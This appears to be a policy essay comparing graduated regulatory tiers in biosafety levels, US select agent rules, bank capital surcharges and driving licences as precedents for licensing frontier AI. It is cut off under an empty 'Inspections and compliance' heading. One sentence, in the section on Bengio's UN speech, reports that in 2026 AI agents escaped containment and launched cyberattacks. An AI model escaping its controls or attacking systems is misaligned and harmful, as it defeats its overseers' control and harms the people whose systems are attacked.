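# Graduated Regulatory Tiers in Biosafety, Nuclear Safeguards, Banking and Aviation as Precedents for Licensing Frontier AI

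## What a tiered regime consists of

In a tiered regulatory regime, an authority sorts the things it oversees into ranked classes, called tiers, and demands more of those in the higher ones. Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, plutonium and enriched uranium, nuclear reactors, large banks and aircraft this way. The usual justification is proportionality. Heavy duties take money and time to meet, so imposing them on everyone would burden many harmless operators, but light duties alone would leave the few dangerous ones under-supervised. The United States and 29 other governments accepted this principle for artificial intelligence in the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which mentions "classifications and categorisations of risk" as one way to apply it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at the request of the state's governor,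 starts its discussion of AI thresholds from that commitment.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers who want to single these models out have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the government. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. No known model had crossed 10^26 when *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*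 appeared in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Grok 4, which the company xAI released later that year, used about five times that amount.

In 2026, after AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called at the UN Security Council for frontier AI to be licensed like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI like nuclear power*, reported that the meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. A candidate for UN secretary-general had made a similar appeal a week earlier, as AFP reported in *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

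### Five working parts

A tiered regime has five parts: a sorting variable, thresholds, duties for each tier, checks that people perform those duties, and a procedure for revising the thresholds. Driving licences are a familiar example that has all five. The EU's current law on them is *Directive (EU) 2025/2205 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), most of which member states must apply from November 2029.

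The *sorting variable* is the quantity or judgement that decides which tier something falls in. It is maximum authorised mass (the most a vehicle may weigh when loaded) for cars, vans and lorries, and mainly the number of passengers for buses. Almost anything countable can be used. A permit programme under the US Clean Air Act sorts factories by tons of pollutant per year, and the EU's Digital Services Act identifies the largest online platforms by monthly users.

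A *threshold* is the value of the sorting variable at which one tier ends and the next begins. An ordinary car licence, category B, covers vehicles up to 3,500 kg that carry no more than eight passengers besides the driver. A driver needs category C1 for vehicles between 3,500 and 7,500 kg and category C for heavier lorries. Minibuses with up to 16 passengers fall in category D1 and larger buses in category D.

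*Duties* grow with the tier. The standard minimum age is 18 for a car, 21 for a heavy lorry and 24 for a large bus, though a certificate of professional competence lowers the lorry and bus minimums to 18 and 21. Car licences normally last 15 years, and lorry and bus licences last five. Lorry and bus applicants must already be entitled to drive a car and must undergo a medical examination, whereas EU member states may let car drivers fill in a self-assessment form instead of having an examination.

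*Checks* come both before and after the licence. Applicants sit theory and driving tests, and police can verify a licence at the roadside through a network that links national authorities. Those authorities must consult one another when they have reason to suspect that an applicant is banned from driving in another member state. Checks matter for deciding who belongs in which tier, as well as for enforcing each tier's duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance".

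*Revision* is the part that designers most easily neglect, and the directive illustrates why it matters. Electric vans and other alternatively fuelled vehicles tend to weigh more than conventional ones, so a van can cross the 3,500 kg threshold because of how it stores energy, even though it does the same job. Legislators therefore made an exception that, from November 2027, allows drivers who have held a car licence for two years to drive alternatively fuelled vehicles of up to 4,250 kg. The European Commission must report by November 2030, and every five years after that, on whether the exception has affected road safety and on new technology that changes vehicle mass. Manufacturers must supply data for the review.

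How fast a regime can adapt depends partly on which part of the law contains each rule. The European Commission can amend the driving licence directive's annexes on driving tests and medical standards itself, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. But the vehicle mass thresholds are in the main text, so changing them takes new legislation.

### Four legal forms that people call licensing

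Calls to "license" AI on the model of older regimes tend to conflate four legal arrangements. These differ in what an authority can do to someone who doesn't meet the requirements, and in whether it acts before or after the risky activity begins.

Under **permission before acting**, an activity is unlawful until an authority approves it, and the applicant has to make the case for approval. Driving licences work this way. In the United States, a company may not build or run a commercial power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves the design, before airlines can put the aircraft into ordinary service. A US laboratory must register with the federal government before it may possess a select agent, a pathogen or toxin on an official list of especially dangerous ones.

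Bengio's proposal also takes this form, since developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) had earlier described three stages at which a government could require a licence: when a company sets up a large computing cluster, when a developer trains a model on it, and when the developer releases the model. For example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. A licence required only at release would not address the risk that a rival state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before then.

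**Classification of working practices** is a looser arrangement. Biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, describe the equipment, building features and working practices appropriate to increasingly hazardous microbes. In the United States, a federal guidance manual sets out the levels, and a laboratory's own institution assesses the work and assigns the level, often because a grant requires it. The laboratory does not generally need a government licence to work at a given level. Some other countries have written similar levels into law.

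The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out **inspection agreed between states**. States make agreements with the agency that let its inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA does not license reactors and cannot fine an operator or shut a plant. If it finds that a state has broken its agreement, its governing board can report the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what follows.

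A **surcharge on an activity already allowed** lets the regulated firm continue the activity if it meets an added requirement. The largest international banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses, based on a score for how much damage their failure would do. The tiers are called buckets, and a bank does not need new permission under this rule to move into a higher one. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the US version, a bank that fails to maintain the extra capital faces restrictions on discretionary bonuses and certain distributions, such as dividends.

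| Regime | What it sorts | Legal form | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety levels | Activity: laboratory work with a given microbe | Classification of practices | The laboratory's institution and its funders; in some countries, state inspectors |
| US select agent rules | Material: listed pathogens and toxins | Permission | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention; Department of Agriculture |
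| IAEA safeguards | Material, and the state that holds it | Inspection agreed between states | IAEA inspectors and governing board |
| Nuclear facility licences | Facility | Permission | National regulators |
| Bank surcharge buckets | Institution | Surcharge | National supervisors; in the US, the Federal Reserve |
| Aircraft certification | Product: the design and its systems | Permission | Aviation authorities, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration |

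The forms can overlap. A US laboratory that studies Ebola virus has to register to possess it and also works at BSL-4. A power reactor in Japan holds a national licence and receives IAEA inspectors. An AI regime could also combine forms, so a precedent for one is only weak evidence about another. The record of bank surcharges, for instance, is little evidence of whether a regulator would manage to refuse a powerful company permission to act.

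### Cliff effects

A cliff effect is a jump in duties or cost caused by a small move across a threshold. For example, a conventional van with a maximum authorised mass of 3,510 kg is practically the same vehicle as one of 3,500 kg, but its driver needs another category of licence, which requires a medical examination and renewal every five years.

Under the 2015 US rules for bank capital surcharges, a score from 130 to 229 adds 1.0 percent of risk-weighted assets (assets counted according to how risky they are) to a bank's required capital, and the next band of scores adds 1.5 percent. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would therefore need another $5 billion of capital if its score rose by one point from 229 to 230, but no additional capital if it rose from 130 to 229. The Federal Reserve listed reducing such cliffs among the aims of its 2026 proposal. The law firm Jones Day's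 *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* (2026) explains that the proposal would do this by using narrower bands, with the surcharge rising in steps of 0.1 percentage points, or $1 billion for the same bank.

Cliffs do harm by treating nearly identical cases differently and by giving firms a reason to stay just below the threshold. When many firms do so, economists call it bunching. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a think tank critical of regulatory thresholds, cites the Durbin Amendment, a US provision that limits the debit card fees of banks with $10 billion or more in assets. ICLE says the rule encouraged banks and financial technology firms to form partnerships mainly to avoid the $10 billion cliff.

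Narrower steps suit a surcharge because money is easy to divide. Permission is harder to divide because a regulator either lets a reactor start or does not, so duties will still jump at the point where a licence becomes compulsory. A legislator can make that jump smaller. Under EU driving rules, for example, a car and trailer that together exceed 3,500 kg but not 4,250 kg can require a short training course or an extra test instead of a new category of licence.

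### Simple thresholds and accurate ones

Every threshold involves a choice between a variable that is easy to measure and one that tracks the danger closely. Vehicle mass, for example, is easy to measure and clearly related to the harm a crash can do, but it doesn't show whether the driver is careful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide them into classes, and that regulators end up counting what they can measure even where they cannot fully measure the risk itself. Heim and Koessler observe that a low threshold for training compute may catch too many models and a high one too few, and that uncertainty about the risk at each level makes it hard to know where to set the threshold.

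More accurate measures of risk can be harder to calculate, as banking shows. Congress set the general threshold for stricter standards on US bank holding companies at $250 billion in total assets, which anyone can look up for a given bank. The score that identifies a globally important bank is a much closer measure of the damage its failure would do. It covers size, links to other institutions, how hard the bank would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. To calculate it, a bank must divide each of twelve indicators by a worldwide total, and the data come from a special report that large banks file every quarter.

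The California working group separates three aspects of ease of measurement that matter for AI. The first is when the measurement becomes available. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test, and learns how widely people use it only after release. A duty that should apply during training cannot depend on a fact that emerges afterwards. The second aspect is whether experts agree on how to measure the quantity, and the third is whether an outsider can verify it without relying on the company. Vehicle mass does well on all three, which helps to explain why licensing authorities have used it for so long.

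A regime can ease the choice by using a crude measure to decide who gets a closer look and a better one to decide what they must do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends training compute as the crude measure. It treats compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, suitable as an initial filter that triggers further scrutiny and some precautions, but not as the direct basis for high-stakes decisions. The US bank rules already work roughly this way. Total assets and a few other dollar amounts determine which companies have to calculate the detailed score each year, and only those that score 130 or more have to hold the extra capital.

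## Biosafety levels: from a pathogen's hazard to a laboratory's containment

Biosafety levels run from BSL-1, which suits a teaching experiment with harmless bacteria, to BSL-4, where staff handle Ebola virus in air-supplied suits. Assigning a level requires judgement, because no instrument measures how dangerous an experiment is. The AI company Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels after this system.

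### From the microbe to the level

An assessment starts with the microbe. Health authorities sort microbes that infect people into four risk groups. The criteria in *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy from the US National Institutes of Health, include how ill the microbe makes people, how many of them die, how it spreads and how small a dose can infect, as well as the population's existing immunity and the availability of vaccines or treatments.

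Risk Group 1 contains microbes that do not make healthy adults ill. Risk Group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 microbes, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, cause serious or lethal disease for which a vaccine or treatment may exist. Risk Group 4 microbes, such as Marburg virus, also cause serious or lethal disease, but there is usually no vaccine or treatment. Someone has to assess any unlisted microbe, because it does not fall into Risk Group 1 by default.

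Assessors next consider what the researchers plan to do. Needles, animals, large volumes of culture and procedures that throw droplets into the air make exposure more likely. Genetic changes can make a microbe more dangerous or less. The NIH draft has fixed rules for a few such cases. Influenza viruses carry their genes in eight segments, and a hybrid virus needs the containment appropriate to whichever parent supplied most of the segments. A hybrid with five segments from a Risk Group 3 virus therefore requires BSL-3. If it contains any gene from the 1918 pandemic virus, it requires BSL-3 with extra precautions. For organisms assembled from many sources, assessors must initially assume that every sequence will work as it did in its original host.

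The lead researcher then proposes a level, and the institution's biosafety committee makes its own assessment, which also covers the rooms and the staff's training and experience. Under the draft, the committee needs at least five members, two of whom have no other tie to the institution. Researchers often handle a Risk Group 3 microbe at BSL-3, but the committee may decide that a particular experiment needs a lower or higher level.

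### What each level adds

Each level keeps the precautions of the one below it and adds more.

| Level | Typical microbes | Practices | Equipment | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand washing, no eating, regular cleaning of work surfaces | Lab coats; gloves and eye protection as needed | A door, a sink and surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Training on the specific microbe, warning signs, restricted access | Ventilated safety cabinets for work that may create splashes or airborne droplets | Self-closing doors, an eyewash and a way to sterilise waste |
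| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacterium | All open work with infectious material inside a cabinet or similar device | Respirators where the assessment calls for them | Two sets of doors, sealed surfaces and air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | Sealed glove-box cabinets or air-supplied suits | A separate building or isolated zone with its own ventilation |

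The largest step in construction is between BSL-2 and BSL-3, where safety starts to depend on how air moves through the building. Even this boundary is somewhat flexible. Under guidance reproduced by Florida State University, existing laboratories that lack double doors or sealed walls may still do routine diagnostic work with BSL-3 microbes in a BSL-2 facility if, among other conditions, air flows into the room and the exhaust goes outdoors.

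### One virus at several levels

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows why the procedure matters as much as the microbe. The virus stayed in Risk Group 3 throughout the pandemic, but the recommended containment varied with the work. In a standard PCR test, staff usually add a chemical early on that breaks the virus apart, before a machine copies fragments of its genetic material. Culturing multiplies live virus to high concentrations. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore advised BSL-2 for routine testing and BSL-3 for culture during the pandemic, and the European Union wrote much the same distinction into law in June 2020. Rapid tests needed no laboratory at all. The World Health Organization (WHO) has used this range, from testing sites to heightened containment, to illustrate how precautions should follow the work.

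### How the boundaries were set

In 1974 the CDC published a classification that grouped disease agents by hazard and linked the groups to rising levels of containment. That year, leading biologists also asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed that containment should match the estimated risk, sorted experiments into classes from minimal to high risk, and advised against a few. They had almost no data on actual harm, so they based the first thresholds on informed guesses.

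NIH turned the Asilomar approach into its Guidelines of 1976, which defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Researchers could also use biological containment, in which the host organisms were weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, a weaker host allowed a lower physical level. NIH began loosening the rules in 1978, as evidence grew that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. In 1984, the CDC and NIH published a joint manual that applied four biosafety levels to work with infectious microbes in general.

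That manual changes slowly. Its sixth edition appeared in 2020, 11 years after the fifth. Potts, an NIH official, says in the presentation *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* that the manual is revised "as needed with no ongoing review" and that the revision had been under way since mid-2015. The NIH Guidelines can change faster because NIH amends individual parts. In April 2024, NIH (2024) added requirements for organisms with gene drives, genetic elements that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows. It had proposed these requirements eight months earlier.

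### Why the WHO moved away from fixed levels

The WHO's earlier manuals also used four levels, but the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, starts with core requirements for every laboratory, including trained staff, good technique, waste treatment and an emergency plan. A laboratory adds "heightened" control measures, or the much rarer "maximum containment" measures, where its own risk assessment shows they are needed. It can therefore add the specific protection it needs without meeting all the engineering requirements of a higher level.

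The WHO objected to the old approach because people equated a microbe's risk group with a biosafety level. A small hospital that only tests samples for a Risk Group 3 virus might conclude that it needs a BSL-3 facility, which it can't afford to build or maintain. According to the WHO, choosing measures to suit the task makes better use of limited resources.

There is also a good case for fixed levels. Writing a sound risk assessment takes expertise, which is often scarcest in the places the WHO most wants to help. Two laboratories can assess the same work differently, and an outside inspector will find it harder to say that either is wrong. A numbered level also gives architects, funders and neighbours a common specification. The United States and the EU have both kept four levels, although the US manual also centres on risk assessment. NIH has asked for comments on whether risk groups are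 still a useful baseline, particularly for genetically modified microbes.

### Law, funding condition or advice

The same biosafety level can be a legal requirement in one country and advice in another. In the United States, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes itself as advisory and "not intended to be a regulatory document", though it acknowledges that some people use it as one. The NIH Guidelines have more force, because institutions that take NIH money must follow them or risk losing it. But the Guidelines cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so they don't apply to a laboratory that grows an unmodified strain of tuberculosis. They may not apply at all to a private company without federal funding, although workplace safety law, local rules and the select agent registration scheme still can.

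EU law requires employers to classify the biological agents their workers handle and to apply specified containment measures. Member states can add to these requirements. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories*, a review that focuses on France, reports that laboratories struggle with many complex rules that vary between countries. Canada goes further and requires a licence for most work with human pathogens in Risk Group 2 or above, regardless of who funds it. In China, BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories need national accreditation, while lower-level laboratories only have to register with local authorities.

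Canada is the closer precedent for a licensing regime. The US arrangement depends on the government paying for the research, so the government has much less leverage over organisations that take no federal money.

### Accidents and compliance

Nobody can confidently state an accident rate for each biosafety level. The available studies count infections or escapes, but they rarely have figures for how many people were working at each level or how many accidents went unreported.

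The microbiologists Robert Pike and Edward Sulkin compiled the oldest large series of laboratory-acquired infections from surveys and literature searches. The CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* summarises their studies, which found 4,079 infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. When they wrote to 5,000 US laboratories around 1950, only a third of the infections they learned of had appeared in the scientific literature.

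*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports a later review that found 309 incidents worldwide between 2000 and 2021, involving 51 pathogens, with eight deaths. Staff made procedural errors in 69.3% of the incidents. Among the pathogens that escaped, 75% belonged to Risk Group 3, 18.8% to Risk Group 2 and about 6% to Risk Group 4. These percentages match 12, 3 and 1 out of 16 escapes, so they rest on very few cases. They also refer to the pathogen's risk group, not the biosafety level at which staff were handling it. Because far fewer laboratories handle Risk Group 4 pathogens, their small share of escapes does not show that BSL-4 work is safer.

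US data on select agents allow a rough estimate of how often laboratory workers are infected. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 releases reported to the CDC from 2004 to 2010. Eleven of these involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to the agents in 2010. If that number had been the same every year, the rate would be about 1.5 infections per 10,000 approved workers per year. The rate among people who regularly handled the agents was probably higher, since approved workers did not necessarily do so.

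In 2003 and 2004, workers caught the first SARS virus despite high containment, in a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan and a BSL-3 institute in Beijing. The person infected in Singapore was a student working with a West Nile virus sample that turned out to be contaminated with SARS. Laboratories at lower levels can also cause many infections. In 2010 and 2011, US investigators linked 109 infections with *Salmonella*, which is ordinarily handled at BSL-2, to exposure in teaching and clinical laboratories. One of the infections was fatal.

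Reporting rules also distort comparisons between levels. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the current NIH Guidelines require a BSL-2 laboratory to report an accident immediately if it causes an overt exposure, but at BSL-3 and BSL-4 a *potential* exposure is enough. Laboratories at higher levels may therefore file more reports only because their duty to report is stricter. Direct evidence on everyday compliance is even scarcer, because US institutions largely check their own compliance, and the share of accidents caused by procedural errors doesn't measure how often staff break procedure without causing an accident.

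NIH's draft policy would improve the incident data. Institutions would have to publish all their incident reports, including those too minor to send to NIH. They could also report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH promises not to hold these reports against institutions when it makes funding decisions, unless the incident caused an infection or an environmental release.

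### The NIH biosafety review

The draft came out of a review that NIH launched in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). It would extend NIH's rules from genetically modified material to unmodified human pathogens and toxins, and reduce scrutiny of safer work. At present, a biosafety committee needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level of any project (NIH, 2026). Under the draft, NIH would decide only first-time requests involving Risk Groups 3 and 4 and certain unusual cases, such as newly discovered agents that have no level. A single committee member could approve work with unmodified Risk Group 2 microbes.

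NIH had planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026. Comments closed on October 19, and in mid-November the draft was still under consideration, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes.

### Dangerous gain-of-function research

A biosafety level governs how to do an experiment safely but provides little guidance on whether to do it. US policy handles that question separately for gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily or infect new hosts. Supporters say this research helps scientists anticipate pandemics and design vaccines, while opponents fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

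In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies suspended 40 projects. The full policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. It lists seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks or achieves any of these, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the result could also have significant negative consequences for society. Research that only has the *potential* for such an outcome can still get funding once an independent board confirms that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research.

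The line between prohibited and reviewable work is thus a judgement about likelihood. The policy explains "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, but it puts no number on that or on "substantial risk". This was deliberate, and the policy is presented as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. A list is easy to apply but misses new threats, whereas a definition by outcome can cover a microbe that nobody has listed but leaves researchers unsure how the policy applies to their work.

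Scientists criticised that uncertainty. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, said the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said it would chill all research on infectious disease. The Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that about half of the suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories were too broad. It told CIDRAP, for *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

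Researchers classify their own proposals under the policy, but they have reasons to be honest. They must attest to their answer in writing, and the review board may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. If one is false, the researcher or institution can lose current funding and up to five years' eligibility for more. The government "strongly" encourages, but does not require, organisations that take no federal research money to adopt equivalent oversight, though failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funding and contracts later. The policy also does not cover most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, until someone proposes to make the agents.

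One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either November 17, 2026 or mid-January 2027. In mid-November, the projects that NIH had identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold.

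## Tier 1 select agents: registration and security for the most dangerous pathogens

Biosafety levels mainly guard against accidents. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which registers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, also tries to prevent theft and deliberate misuse. The strictest security requirements apply to a subset called Tier 1, which includes smallpox virus, Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

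*Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* (Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues, 2022) describes how Congress built the system in stages. A 1996 law regulated the transfer of listed agents. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in autumn 2001, killing five people, Congress restricted who could have access to the agents and required laboratories to secure them.

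### A licence tied to a list

CDC regulates the agents that threaten people, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates those that threaten animals or plants. The two agencies share responsibility for agents such as anthrax that threaten both people and animals. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the select agent rules apply to universities, companies and government laboratories regardless of who pays for the work.

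An applicant tells the programme which agents it wants, what it will do with them, in which rooms, and who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which normally lasts three years. A laboratory that later wants to add an agent or a room needs further approval. Registration is free, but CDC estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the work takes a biosafety officer 12 hours a week for eight months, at a cost of about $29,000. Approval can be slow. Of the 15 applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024.

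Everyone with access must pass an FBI check, which searches electronic records for facts that legally disqualify a person, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use. Each approval lasts three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people who were legally barred, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. Four people appealed unsuccessfully.

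Laboratories also need approval to transfer an agent, and the recipient must be registered for it. Hospital and other diagnostic laboratories are exempt because they can't know in advance what a patient's sample contains. If they find a select agent, they must secure it, report it, and then destroy it or send it to a registered laboratory.

The programme grades violations as low, moderate or serious under its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. It can offer a laboratory a voluntary corrective action plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to federal investigators for possible fines. The 2002 law set the maximum fine at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is a crime that carries up to five years in prison.

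### What Tier 1 adds

| | Every select agent | Extra duties for Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | FBI records check | Employer assesses suitability before access and keeps monitoring it |
| Building | Barriers and access controls based on the site's own risk assessment | At least three barriers, plus intrusion alarms |
| Emergencies | Written response plan | Limit on the security force's response time; plans for alarm failure and for notifying law enforcement |
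| Training | Annual refresher | Annual briefing on threats from insiders |
| Health | Biosafety precautions suited to the agent | Occupational health programme for staff with access |

The suitability assessment covers problems that a records check can miss, such as a scientist with no criminal record whose behavior worries colleagues. The employer has to judge whether each person is trustworthy and reliable, and staff must report concerns about themselves and one another. The regulations leave much of the method to the employer, so two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same person. The annual report counts the people excluded by the FBI check but not those turned down by employers, so it is hard to tell how demanding the assessments are.

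Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, guards or police must reach the first security barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm or a report of an incident. A laboratory that cannot arrange this may instead install barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until guards or police arrive, so a remote laboratory can comply without hiring its own guards.

### How Tier 1 began

Before Tier 1, the security rules made little formal distinction between smallpox and much less dangerous agents. A 2010 White House fact sheet, *Executive Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, gave two reasons for change: work with select agents had expanded greatly since 2001, and there was new information about who had carried out the anthrax attacks. The FBI had concluded that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who died before he could stand trial. Ivins had authorised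 access to anthrax, and locks and records checks alone offer little protection against an insider with such access.

The White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010), which President Obama signed that July, called for security in proportion to risk while limiting the burden on legitimate research. It directed the health and agriculture departments to place in Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating damage to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. A panel of federal experts advised on the choice, and the departments put the tier into effect through rules published in October 2012. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) is the human health version of those rules.

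These criteria produce a different ranking from biosafety levels. Tier 1 includes the anthrax bacterium, which laboratories often handle at BSL-2 or BSL-3, but not Lassa fever virus, which requires BSL-4. It also includes foot-and-mouth disease virus, which rarely infects people, because an outbreak could devastate livestock farming.

### How agents enter and leave the list

The law requires CDC to review its list at least every two years. It must consider an agent's effect on health, how contagious it is, the available treatments and vaccines, and anything else the health secretary thinks appropriate. CDC breaks these down into more specific questions, such as how easy the agent is to produce and how long it survives in the air.

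The latest full revision took much longer than two years. CDC asked for comments in March 2020, proposed changes in January 2024 and published the final rule that December. CDC can make urgent additions faster. In November 2021, during this review, it added hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19.

The main change in the 2024 rule was to remove three species of *Brucella* from the select agent list. These bacteria cause a disease in livestock and occasionally in people. The disease rarely spreads between people, seldom kills and responds to antibiotics. Farmers and scientists said the controls were holding back better tests and animal vaccines. Of the 335 comments CDC received in 2020, almost five years before the change took effect, 325 supported removing at least one of the species. CDC still recommends BSL-3 precautions for *Brucella*, but laboratories no longer need to register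 to possess it.

CDC also moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, although nine of the ten comments on the proposal opposed the move. Eight of those nine argued that CDC had not shown why Nipah belonged there ahead of other Risk Group 4 agents. CDC cited the virus's spread between people, low infectious dose, lasting neurological effects and fatality rate of 40–100%. The change cost laboratories almost nothing, because all eight organisations registered for Nipah already met Tier 1 requirements for another agent.

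CDC concluded that the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin did not meet the standard for Tier 1, though the toxin did, and proposed to remove them from Tier 1. Some laboratories objected that a single experiment can involve both, so staff would have to work out which rules applied at each step. CDC agreed that this would be confusing and hard to inspect, and it kept the bacteria in Tier 1, accepting a less accurate boundary because it was easier to follow. After this revision, 13 of the 44 entries on CDC's lists, including those it shares with USDA, were in Tier 1.

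Pillai and colleagues tested whether a numerical score could make decisions about the list more consistent. They scored 73 pathogens from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, with higher scores for greater concern. They multiplied each score by a weight for the importance of the criterion and added up the results:

total score = Σ (weight × score)

They calculated one total for how feasible an attack would be and another for its consequences, then looked for a pair of thresholds that would identify select agents. They tried thousands of combinations of weights to see how much the weights mattered. They also invented four pathogens that plainly did not belong on the list, such as one that scored 10 on almost everything but could not infect people, and rejected any weights that let one of them qualify.

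The results agreed well with the existing list, but some pathogens fell close to any threshold the researchers tried. Experts also disagreed about the weights. Ten of 13 ranked the fatality rate as the most important criterion, but its average rank was only 2.8, so at least one of the others must have ranked it much lower. Data on survival in the air and on infectious doses were often missing. A score would make the reasoning easier to check, but experts would still have to choose the weights and estimate the missing data.

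### Weakened strains, small amounts and genetic sequences

A listing can cover material that poses little danger, so the rules allow exceptions. A laboratory can ask the programme to exclude a weakened strain. If the programme agrees, it publishes the decision so that others can use the strain too. The 2024 report records only one new request, for a weakened African swine fever virus, which USDA refused.

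Exclusions work only if people can tell the strains apart. CDC excludes clade II of the monkeypox virus, the milder of its two main branches. It had considered listing only clade I by name but decided against this because common tests did not identify the clade. Material of unknown clade therefore remains a select agent, and anyone who wants the exclusion must be able to show that it applies.

The rules exempt small amounts of toxins. A lead researcher may hold up to 1,000 mg of ricin without registering, but only 1 mg of the much more potent botulinum toxin. CDC bases such limits partly on government models of how many people an attacker could harm with a given quantity. In 2024 it used these models to raise the limit for certain conotoxins, which come from marine snails, from 100 to 200 mg.

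Genetic engineering creates a harder problem, because a researcher can change an organism gradually, and regulators must decide at what point it is no longer the listed agent. *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (National Academies, 2010) examined whether DNA sequences could provide a clearer boundary, and concluded that scientists could not reliably predict whether an unfamiliar organism would be dangerous from its sequence alone. Comparing a sequence with those of known select agents was more realistic, but can miss a threat that resembles none of them.

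The current list defines agents in several ways. It covers any virus that taxonomists place in the Ebola genus, and it defines the regulated conotoxins by a pattern of amino acids. It defines the SARS hybrids by whether someone deliberately inserted genes that help the original SARS virus cause disease. The rules also cover synthetic genetic material that can produce an infectious listed virus or encode a listed toxin. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) criticises the programme for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern. When a commenter raised a similar issue in 2024, CDC said it would study the risk further but did not change the rule.

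### Inspections and compliance

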